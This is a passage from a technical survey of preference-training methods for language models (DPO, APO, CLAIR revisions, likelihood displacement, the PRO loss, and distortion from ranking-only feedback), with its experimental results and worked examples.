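The 7.65-point gain closed 45% of the gap between the small model and GPT-4-turbo on the June questions. CLAIR leads in every column.

### Good winners that made the model worse

CLAIR has an obvious advantage over the two judged datasets because GPT-4-turbo wrote its winners. A comparison with the Stronger Preferred dataset tests whether that alone explains the result. GPT-4-turbo also wrote that dataset's winners, but from scratch, so nothing limits how much they differ from the losers in tone, structure or length.

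Training on these pairs mostly lowered the model's score. On the June questions, all four objectives that contrast a winner with a loser left the model below its starting score, even at their best checkpoints. DPO lost 5.00 points at best and 6.94 on average, and APO-down lost 12.51 on average. On the August questions, KTO and APO-down showed small gains, but DPO and APO-zero were still worse than no training.

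Imitating only the winning answers gave a gain of 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August, so those answers were good enough to learn from. The damage appeared when training also used the contrast with the losing answers. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that irrelevant differences can mislead training.

Developers could not have detected the problem from the usual training curves. On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, the margin between winner and loser grew similarly for CLAIR and Stronger Preferred. A contrastive loss falls whichever difference between the answers the model learns, and the resulting models diverged only on the benchmark.

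The control does not perfectly isolate the effect of irrelevant differences. A fresh GPT-4-turbo answer is also further from the model's own writing than a revision is, and that distance could disrupt training even if every difference were an improvement. A better test would hold the distance constant and vary only how relevant the differences are.

### How much of the gain to credit to CLAIR

The figure of 7.65 comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which the researchers picked using the same questions they report results on. Because they also picked the best objective, it is the best of 90 checkpoints for that dataset. They selected checkpoints for the other three datasets in the same way, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but all the best-checkpoint figures are probably too high. The mean gain of 2.93 better indicates what a developer would get without testing each checkpoint.

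The June version has 988 questions, so a score near 47% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. CLAIR's best checkpoint beat the on-policy judge's by 3.0 points there and by only 0.6 in August. More than half of CLAIR's June gain came from the 267 questions taken from TriviaQA, where the score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On the 231 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. These two subsets make up half the test, while the small subsets are too noisy to interpret individually.

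With plain DPO, the June advantage disappears. CLAIR pairs gained 0.55 points at the best checkpoint and lost 1.68 on average, while on-policy judged pairs gained 4.00 at the best checkpoint and 0.56 on average. In August the best checkpoints were about level, at 5.05 and 5.20. Switching an existing DPO pipeline to CLAIR and changing nothing else would have brought little benefit.

The team also used AlpacaEval, in which a model judges answers without a key and a statistical correction is meant to remove the effect of length. On-policy judging with APO-down gained 7.63 points there, against 5.08 for CLAIR with APO-zero. The researchers trust MixEval-Hard more because it has known answers and was practical to run on every checkpoint. They also note that AlpacaEval's correction can fail when a model always writes more than the baseline. This may explain why imitating the Stronger Preferred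 winners scored a suspicious 6.99, since that model's answers had grown by 1,883 characters. It does little to explain why on-policy judging beat CLAIR, because the on-policy model's answers grew by 386 characters and CLAIR's by 520.

That last number also shows that revision doesn't remove the bias towards longer answers, even though the researchers had discarded revisions that changed the length too much. This and other filters left about 29,000 CLAIR pairs, not 32,000. The researchers suggest instructing the reviser not to add length. A developer could also ask for only one kind of improvement. The prompt requested clarity, correctness and engagement together, so the label still doesn't identify which of the three made the revision better.

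### Smaller edits

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* leaves open how much a revision should change. A tiny edit may add little quality, and a large one brings back irrelevant differences. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Their annotators compared two long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, marked passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. They marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer on average, with almost four reasons for each. An ordinary label would reduce all of this to one verdict. Annotating a pair this way took 455 seconds, against 419 for a plain comparison.

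Llama then rewrote its own answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. The result was a chain of 277 starting answers and 1,303 edits. The researchers trained on several kinds of pair from this material and had four people compare the resulting models' answers. They converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons:

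| Training data | Elo rating (human judges) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| Imitation of the fully revised answers | 1377 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 1525 |
| Original answer and its full revision | 1612 |
| Each step and the next, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Each step and the next, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

Pairs made by revising an answer worked better than pairs made by ranking answers, in line with the CLAIR result. Imitating the revised answers alone did not help, so the benefit again seems to come from the contrast within each pair. But smaller differences between the answers were not reliably better. Pairs with only the first edit did worse than pairs with the full revision, and splitting the revision into steps gave a gain too small to be statistically significant.

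There were only 263 comparisons, on 40 prompts, and the confidence intervals are wide. The methods also differed in more than their data. The model trained on revised pairs had already learned to imitate the full revisions and did best with APO-down, whereas the ranked pairs were used to train the original model, which did best with DPO. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that some intermediate steps may be worse than the original answer, because a half-edited answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose.

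Near-identical pairs can also make training fail, as when CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on the stepwise edits and training could collapse into degenerate output. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes a related effect, in which DPO lowers the probability of the winning answer, especially when the two answers barely differ. This probably happens because the answers share most of their later text, so lowering the probability of the loser's sentences also lowers the probability of the same sentences in the winner. A variant called DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the winner becomes less probable than it was under the reference model, and the Bielik team reports that it does better than standard DPO on pairs with small edit distances. DPO-Positive reduces the side effects of minimal pairs but does not make the pairs more informative.

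Small edits suit mathematics because an otherwise sound solution can fail at a single step. In the method from *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), the model tries each problem twice. If one attempt is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair. If both are wrong, the method pairs a wrong attempt with a corrected version, which supplies the winner the model failed to find and is meant to depart from the attempt only at the critical error. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) also replaces the text at the point of failure but trains the model only towards the replacement. A DPO version would also push the model away from the original text, and the researchers leave a systematic comparison of the two to future work.

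### Pairs with little in common

Some recent results count against the view that pairs should be as similar as possible. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the winners affects DPO's performance most, and that more contrastive pairs help largely because their winners are better. This could explain why full revisions beat first edits in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues. But it fits poorly with the Stronger Preferred result, where DPO made the model worse even though the winners were good enough to imitate.

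The shortcut of pairing a large model's answer with a small model's also works in practice, although the two answers share little wording. The Olmo 3 team used it with two Qwen3 models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on reasoning problems, taking every rejected answer from one weak 3-billion-parameter model and the preferred answers from increasingly capable models. As the gap widened, scores on mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed, but scores on science and programming improved steadily.

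One possible explanation is where the losing answers came from. In the Stronger Preferred dataset they came from the model being trained, so DPO pushed that model away from its own way of writing, including whatever was good about it. In Lee and colleagues' data they came from a much weaker model, whose faults were worth avoiding. The size of the quality gap may matter too. If a pair has ten irrelevant differences and one relevant one, enlarging the relevant one improves the balance, as does removing some of the irrelevant ones. *DCRM* (2025) uses this balance to measure pair quality, comparing the difference between two answers' reward scores with their distance in wording and in probability under the reference model.

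Lee and colleagues also tested whether correctness was the difference that mattered. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four kinds of pair, in which the winner and the loser could each be right or wrong. All four kinds raised its mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and the conventional pairs, with a right winner and a wrong loser, did best. Pairs with a wrong winner and a right loser should have lowered the score if the model were learning mainly from correctness, so Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. However, the gains are small and could also come from an effect of training common to all four kinds of pair.

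Another experiment also supports their conclusion. A model judge rated the solutions for factual grounding, overall strategy, arithmetic, relevance and how well each step followed from the one before. The researchers then trained on only the pairs with the largest gap on one of these qualities. Selecting by the gap in how well steps followed worked most consistently, and training on 5,000 pairs chosen for their gaps matched or beat training on all 16,500. The researchers left the answers unchanged and used the separate ratings to choose which differences to train on.

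## Whether the preferred answer was good

Even when a pair differs in the right way, the preferred answer may not be worth copying, because the label only compares it with the other answer in the pair. Suppose the preferred answer deserves 8 out of 10 and the other deserves 6. The label is correct, and the difference between the answers may be exactly the one that matters. But a model whose own answers usually deserve 9 would get worse if it learned to write like the preferred answer.

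The example comes from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, and it applies to UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the dataset's winning answers, judging by rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. A weaker model could learn from those answers, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct might pick up bad habits from them even if every label were right.

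### One loss, three outcomes

DPO's reward for an answer, apart from the term that cancels, is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, written $r_w$ for the winner and $r_l$ for the loser. Both start at zero. A positive reward means the answer has become more likely since training began, and a negative reward means it has become less likely.

The DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It falls if the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely, but also if both become more likely and the winner gains more, or if both become less likely and the loser drops further. The resulting models can be very different.

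Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) is a family of losses that also specify a direction. The two versions in the Llama-3-8B experiment are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

APO-zero falls when the winner becomes more likely and when the loser becomes less likely. The first term of APO-down falls as the winner becomes less likely, and the second falls as the winner pulls ahead of the loser. Here are all three losses for three pairs with the same gap of 2:

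| Outcome | $r_w$ | $r_l$ | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner up, loser down | 1 | −1 | 0.127 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Both down | −1 | −3 | 0.127 | −0.22 | −0.61 |
| Both up | 3 | 1 | 0.127 | −0.22 | 0.07 |

A lower loss is better, so APO-zero favours the first outcome and APO-down the second, while DPO treats all three as equally good.

The losses also differ in how their effect on the winner changes during training. In the second row, DPO's upward push on the winner has dropped to 24% of its initial strength because the gap is already wide, even though the winner has become much less likely. APO-zero's push is still at 79% of its initial strength because it depends only on the winner's own reward. APO-down at first lowers only the loser, then starts to lower the winner once a gap has opened.

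### Which objective suited which data

The Llama-3-8B experiment compared these objectives on four datasets built from the same prompts. The table gives the gain in points on the June questions at the best of 18 checkpoints, with the mean gain over all 18 in brackets. The paired version of KTO pushes the winner's reward above $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. That divergence is never negative, so this objective also pushes the model to make winners more likely.

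| Dataset | DPO | Paired KTO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 (−0.74) | −1.00 (−2.89) | 0.80 (−1.99) | 2.70 (0.64) |
| On-policy judge | 4.00 (0.56) | 2.45 (−0.51) | 4.65 (0.02) | 3.65 (1.60) |
| CLAIR | 0.55 (−1.68) | 2.15 (0.79) | 7.65 (2.93) | −1.05 (−5.22) |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 (−6.94) | −1.20 (−5.21) | −1.70 (−2.72) | −6.50 (−12.51) |

The researchers explain the pattern by comparing the quality of the winners with that of the model's own answers. The off-policy winners came mostly from weaker models, so it helped to make them less likely, and APO-down did best. GPT-4-turbo wrote the CLAIR winners, so it helped to make them more likely, and APO-zero did best. The on-policy winners were the model's own better attempts, only slightly above its usual standard, so the choice mattered less. With on-policy data, APO-zero had the best single checkpoint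 and APO-down had the best mean on both the June and the August questions.

The CLAIR result is the strongest evidence for this account, because the two APO losses differ by more than 8 points on both measures. On the off-policy data, APO-down's lead over DPO at the best checkpoint is only 1.6 points, about one standard error of a single score. The results on the Stronger Preferred dataset don't fit the account. Its winners also came from GPT-4-turbo, so APO-zero should have helped, but it lowered the June score, and the August score fell by 12 points on average. Only imitating the winners raised the score on both the June and August questions, so choosing a direction did not reliably make up for pairs full of irrelevant differences.

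On held-out pairs, DPO first raised the rewards much as APO-zero did, then lowered them as APO-down did. The researchers say DPO was never the best objective on any dataset, and they think this shift explains why. DPO was never the best on MixEval-Hard, but on AlpacaEval it did best on the off-policy data, gaining 2.94 points against 2.40 for APO-down.

To choose between the APO losses, a developer has to know whether the winning answers are better than the model's own, and the labels don't record this. One dataset may also contain some winners that are better and some that are worse. The researchers suggest scoring each pair with an existing reward model before training and choosing the loss for each pair separately, but they didn't test this. The right choice can also change as the model improves. That may be why APO-down worked best for CH-Wang and colleagues, whose model had already learned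 to imitate the revised answers.

### Prompts the model already handles well

A model can also be good on some prompts and poor on others. *Explicit Preference Optimization* proves that DPO and a broad class of similar losses cannot improve the model on the poor prompts without making it worse on some of the good ones. The proof defines the ideal model as one that gives answers in proportion to people's preferences. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the ideal model chooses A over B 60% of the time.

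Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A to B on each of two prompts. The reference model already gives A 60% of the time on the first prompt but only 10% on the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the predicted chance of A winning is 60%, which requires $r_A-r_B=\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ on both prompts. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A by the same factor, $e^{0.41/\beta}$, on both. With $\beta\approx 0.16$, that factor is 13.5, which raises the second prompt from 10% to the ideal 60% but moves the first from 60% to 95%. With $\beta=10$, both percentages barely change.

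*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states that, in general, DPO raises an answer's probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current model. At the start of training all rewards are zero, so the implied chance is 50% however often the model already gives that answer. A developer who wants the majority's favourite every time might welcome the move to 95%, so the proof matters most to those who want the model to keep some variety in its answers.

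Many datasets have only one labelled pair per prompt, which makes the problem worse. The observed preference for the winner is then 100%, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens. *Explicit Preference Optimization* points out that the minimum no longer depends on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Only practical limits such as stopping early keep the trained model near its starting point. The paper proposes two replacement losses that include the reference model explicitly and can leave the model unchanged on good prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, one of them won 20.3% of comparisons after correction for length, against 16.7% for DPO, although the uncorrected rates were the same.

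### Likelihood displacement

Researchers have often observed the second outcome, in which both answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log-probability of the winners falls along with the loss. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, other answers must then become more likely. They call the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

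Some earlier explanations blamed long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues used a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first trained each model to give the preferred word and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the winner's probability during training, averaged over ten runs:

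| Model | Preference | Winner's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Forms of "yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yes" and "yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "no" and "never", and other forms of "sure" |

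When the two words had opposite meanings, the preferred word mostly lost probability to other spellings of itself, which does no harm. When they had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning often gained probability.

The cause lies in how a language model scores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers $h$, called a hidden embedding, and each word $z$ has its own list $W_z$. A word's score is the product of the two lists, added up entry by entry. Razin and colleagues show that if training prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the log-probability of any other word changes in proportion to

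$$W_z\cdot(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l})$$

plus a term that is the same for every word. Suppose, for illustration, that each word has two entries, one for how negative it is and one for how short it is, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), so training moves the model towards words that are shorter and less negative. The score of "Never" changes by −3, that of "No" by −1 and that of "Yes" by +3. "No" has pulled ahead of "Never", as the label asked, but "Yes" has gained most.

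For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues add up these embeddings over the winner to get $H_w$ and over the loser to get $H_l$, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. The researchers took five groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained on each group separately. The probability of the preferred answers fell more in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Ranking pairs by edit distance did not predict the fall. But UltraFeedback answers mostly come from different models and share little wording, so that comparison is weak evidence about deliberately minimal edits, like those for which the Bielik team saw the probability of preferred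 answers fall.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Displacement was harmful when the same researchers trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, they sampled two answers from the model. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals.

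After DPO, the share of training prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the share that Gemma-2B-IT refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop. Where both answers were refusals, the label meant only that one was better than the other, but training made both less likely and made answers that complied with the request more likely.

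Razin and colleagues found that training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. The pairs they removed were mostly those with two refusals or two non-refusals. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the preferred answer's probability also raised the refusal rate, but by less.

The advice to use clearly distinct answers seems to conflict with the case for minimal revisions, which holds that similar answers help to isolate the relevant difference. The Llama-3-8B experiment suggests that both can be right. Training on CLAIR pairs improved the model only a little with DPO but a lot with APO-zero, which keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer. Similar answers may therefore be useful only with a loss that stops this probability from falling, though nobody has shown that such a fall caused DPO's poor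 result on those pairs.

It is less clear how often displacement does harm. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves a model's general ability to follow instructions, so much of the displacement may be benign. The risk seems greater in mathematics, where only a few of the possible answers are correct. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several earlier works found that DPO tends to lower performance there. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found displacement on a held-out test set, where the preferred answers became much less likely.

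### Likelihood underdetermination

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to the loss. If the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser both rise or fall by the same amount, the DPO loss doesn't change. They call this likelihood underdetermination, because the loss doesn't determine the absolute probabilities. In practice these tend to fall, because a trained model gives sensible answers a much higher probability than meaningless text, so any forgetting during training tends to lower the probabilities of both answers. Once the gap between the two is wide, the loss no longer pushes them back up.

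Guo and colleagues split the loss into two parts to find out where the constraint goes missing. With $d=r_w-r_l$, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(d)=-\tfrac12 d-\tfrac12\log\big[\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

The first part uses the label, pushing the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The second part is the same whichever answer won. It is smallest when $d=0$ and grows as the gap widens in either direction, so it penalizes moving away from the reference model. When the gap is large in the winner's favor, the two parts nearly cancel and training on the pair almost stops.

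In theory the penalty should cover every pair of possible answers, which would hold the whole model near the reference. Standard DPO calculates it only for the labelled pairs, so it compares each winner only with its loser. But the penalty needs no labels, so there is no reason to restrict it to labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that if it covers all answers and a best solution exists, the absolute probabilities are no longer arbitrary. Unlabelled answers all change by the same factor, $C$. Labelled answers that win more than half of their comparisons change by a factor above $C$, and those that win less than half by a factor below it. Unlabelled answers normally hold nearly all the probability, so $C$ is close to 1 and a clear winner ends up more likely than it began.

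Nobody can go through all possible answers, so the PRO method treats all the unlabelled ones as a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled answers, which takes almost no extra computation. For pairwise labels, PRO amounts to DPO with invented ties between the hyper response and both the winner and the loser. If the labelled answers get half the weight in the penalty and hold little of the model's probability, the loss for one pair is lowest when the winner's reward is about 0.53 and the loser's is about −0.53. DPO's loss for such a pair has no minimum, because widening the gap between the two rewards always reduces it.

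### How well the remedy worked

Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. As DPO training progressed, the model's answers became much longer and won less often. With PRO, length and win rate stayed steady. KTO, which scores answers one at a time, should have avoided the problem, but the average length still grew from 113.6 to 235.6 and the win rate fell by 6.64%.

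They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results over a range of $\beta$. The pairwise version of PRO scored 29.0 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, against 19.2 for DPO. Its lead was smaller on AlpacaEval 2, at 20.2% against 18.4% after correction for length, and DPO was slightly ahead on the ARC science questions, at 61.8 against 61.3. The benefit was therefore uneven, though PRO was rarely much worse than the best alternative.

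In another test the researchers threw away 99% of the good answers, leaving almost only examples to avoid. With the settings that had worked on the full dataset, PRO won only 5.6% of comparisons and KTO 22.6%, and both models produced repetitive, meaningless text. Strengthening PRO's penalty raised its win rate to 57.2%, higher than the 53.4% it had reached with all the data. Examples to avoid give a model little information about what to write instead, so the penalty has to keep it close to sensible text.

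As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, one weakness of the hyper response is that it fixes the total probability of the unlabelled answers but not how they share it. They argue that this matters little because most of those answers start out extremely unlikely. In the refusal experiment, however, the unlabelled answers would have included both other refusals and harmful replies. PRO would make the winning refusal more likely, which might help, but it does not directly prevent probability from moving among the unlabelled answers. The researchers did not test this case.

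### When a falling probability can help

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) argues that winners ought to become less likely. Before running DPO, developers often train the model to imitate the winning answers and then use the result as the reference model. If the imitation is good, the winners look like samples from the reference model. The average reward of such samples under the best model, $\pi^*$, is

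$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

which is negative unless the two models are identical. In the example with the blue sky, where the reference model gave A and B half the time each and training with $\beta=1$ raised A to 73%, A's log-probability rises by 0.38 and B's falls by 0.62. The average change is −0.12, although the model has improved. On this view, a model that has learned to do better than its examples should give them less often.

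The argument is sound, but it shows only that the average over typical reference answers must fall, not where their probability goes. In the sky example it goes to A, but for long answers it usually goes to text that no annotator has compared. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* points out that DPO's loss doesn't directly make good answers more likely if they are missing from the data, so any gain there depends on how the network generalises, which is a question for the theory of coverage. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a small example of this risk, a synthetic problem with eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one that was missing from the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, without any evidence that it was good. PPO avoided this more easily because it explicitly penalises drift.

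Experiments support both sides. APO-down, which is designed to make winners less likely, did best on UltraFeedback's mediocre winners and very badly on CLAIR's good ones. The refusal experiment shows that the probability that winners lose can go to harmful answers even if the winners were good. But ordinary DPO is hard to beat in general use. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants did better than the original after a correction for multiple testing. Many of the variants in the literature aim to prevent displacement, so either displacement does less harm on typical data than their designers assume or the remedies have drawbacks.

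## What is lost when the strength of a preference is not recorded

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot. Version A corrects dangerous medical advice on one prompt, and version B has slightly better spelling and style on two others. The medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, so A is worth far more, even though B wins two of the three comparisons. Every label is correct, and every winner may be a good answer, but the labels don't record how much better each winner is.

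Ordinal feedback, such as a preference pair, only ranks answers, while cardinal feedback, such as a mark out of ten or a sum of money, measures how good an answer is or how large an improvement is.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can make up for missing preference strengths by using more rankings. Two developers might agree on the better answer to every prompt, even though one cares most about medicine and the other about style. They would collect identical datasets, so any training algorithm would give them the same model. If only two models are available and each developer needs a different one, one of them gets the wrong model. This differs from the problem of mixed standards because no annotators disagree. The proof does not show how bad the wrong choice can be.

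### Training as routing

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that training on rankings can end far from the best model, even with unlimited, error-free labels collected online for any pair of answers the algorithm chooses.

Their simplified language model has two parts. Pretraining leaves it with a fixed set of abilities, which they call circuits, and each ability turns a request into an answer. The other part is a router:

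$$q\;\xrightarrow{\;\phi\;}\;z\;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\;s,\qquad \text{answer}=s(q)$$

The function $\phi$ turns the request $q$ into an internal representation $z$, and $g$ picks an ability $s$ for that representation, possibly at random. Preference training can change the router but not the abilities. There are far more possible requests than representations, so the model must treat many different requests alike. For instance, the representation often doesn't show at the outset whether a mathematics problem will need careful checking.

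Zhao and colleagues support this picture with findings that reinforcement learning can work with a single training example, that models learn from worked solutions containing mistakes, and that pretrained models already show the behaviours that reasoning models use. Their theorems don't cover training that creates new abilities, but Whitfill and Slocum's proof doesn't depend on routing.

### Three requests and three abilities

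Take a model so crude that it cannot tell three requests apart and must use one ability for all of them. The values of the answers are:

| | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Request 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Request 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

For each request, the best answer gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none. This ranks the abilities in the same order as their average win rates. A comes first, although C's values have a much higher total. In the general version by Zhao and colleagues, that total is $2-2a+b$ for any $a$ and $b$ with $2a<b$, and the table uses $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$.

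A reward model fitted to these labels, with every pair equally common, gives A a score of about 0.47, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.47. If the reference model uses each ability a third of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best model under these scores uses A 99% of the time. This raises the average value per request from 0.63 to 0.67, while always using C would have given 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues call C a compromise candidate because it does well on all three requests but is never the best choice for any of them. Rankings would be enough if the model could tell the requests apart, since it could then give each one its top-ranked answer. The loss occurs when a model trained only on rankings has to make trade-offs between requests.

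### How large the loss can be

The usual measure of such a loss is distortion, which Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006 to study elections. In the setting of Zhao and colleagues it is a ratio:

$$\text{distortion}=\frac{\text{average value of the best model that training could reach}}{\text{average value of the model that training produced}}$$

The distortion in the three-request example is 2.7 divided by 2, or 1.35. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can be much larger. For any pretrained model with $m$ abilities, and any method of training on rankings, some set of values makes the distortion at least a constant times $\sqrt{m}$. This holds even if the values for each request lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

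The proof fixes the rankings first and chooses the sizes afterwards. Suppose there are 100 abilities.

1. Divide the requests into ten groups so that, however the model sorts requests into representations, each group is about equally common in nearly every representation. A random division does this with positive probability, because there are so many more requests than representations.
2. Let requests in group 1 rank ability 1 highest, requests in group 2 rank ability 2 highest, and so on. All of them rank the remaining abilities in the same fixed order. The training method receives these rankings and produces a model.
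3. For each representation, that model must neglect at least one of the ten favoured abilities, using it no more than 10% of the time. Now choose the values. Requests in the neglected ability's group value it at nearly 1 and everything else at nearly 0. Requests in the other nine groups value every ability at about 0.01. None of this contradicts the rankings.

The trained model gets an average value of at most about $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.01=0.019$. A model that used the neglected ability for each representation would get about $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.01=0.109$, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 abilities and 100 groups, the ratio is about 51.

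Gölz and colleagues also use distortion, but their voters are annotators who disagree, whereas the voters here are requests. The loss therefore remains even if one perfectly consistent person provides every label.

Like most distortion bounds, this one concerns the worst case, and no one can count the abilities in a real model. The construction also needs an annotator to rank answers that are almost equally good. In step 3, the annotator is nearly indifferent on nine requests in ten, and a "no real difference" option would reveal which ones. Zhao and colleagues themselves suggest such an option, with a tie as the default unless one answer is significantly better, though they expect it to work only where a coarse idea of success is enough. Near-ties are common in practice. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gave equal ratings to the two answers in about 17% of UltraFeedback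 pairs.

### A test with backtracking

Zhao and colleagues think careful reasoning is a compromise candidate. A model that backtracks stops in the middle of a solution to recheck or redo a step. On an easy problem this just makes the answer longer, but on a hard one it can turn a wrong answer into a right one. A model that can't tell whether a problem is easy or hard has to backtrack often on both or seldom on both.

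Two findings suggest that reasoning models have learned caution as a general habit. In DeepSeek R1's answers to ten problems, Gemini 2.0 Pro classified the vast majority of backtracks as unnecessary. Inserting the word "not" into models' reasoning every 100 tokens also lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40% to 28%, while a version fine-tuned on R1's reasoning stayed at 56%. Deleting a few characters every 100 tokens lowered both models' accuracy, but less for the fine-tuned one.

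They then tested whether preference labels would discourage the habit. They took 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from the LiveBench benchmark, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each question ten times with a lot of randomness. After discarding wrong answers, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro played the annotator and chose between them. Its instructions were either a standard set modelled on those for InstructGPT or a short request to pick the better solution. The table gives the share of pairs in which it preferred each kind of answer:

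| Comparison | Instructions | LiveBench: backtracking / direct | MATH: backtracking / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest backtracking answer against shortest direct one | Standard | 41% / 52% | 22% / 78% |
| | Short | 30% / 70% | 6% / 94% |
| Shortest answer of each kind | Standard | 44% / 56% | 28% / 72% |
| | Short | 30% / 70% | 22% / 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as annotator | Standard | 19% / 74% | 28% / 72% |
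| | Short | 19% / 78% | 22% / 78% |

The direct answer won in every row. Length explains part of this, since the margin on MATH shrank when both answers were the shortest of their kind. The standard instructions warn against long or rambling answers, but the preference for direct answers was at least as strong under the short instructions, which don't mention length.

The samples are small. The LiveBench shares of 41% and 52% can't both come from 50 pairs, but they and the other LiveBench figures fit a sample of 27, probably because many questions did not yield a correct answer of each kind. If the sample was 27, the LiveBench margin under the standard instructions was three pairs, too few to show a preference. The MATH figures for the last two comparisons are identical, which could be chance or a copying error.

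A simulated annotator can show what a training pipeline would reward if it used that model and those instructions for labelling, as many pipelines do, but not what people would choose. Model judges have their own preferences, which vary. In Rafailov and colleagues' work, GPT-4 favoured longer summaries than people did. A person who can't follow the mathematics might find a visible check reassuring or tiresome.

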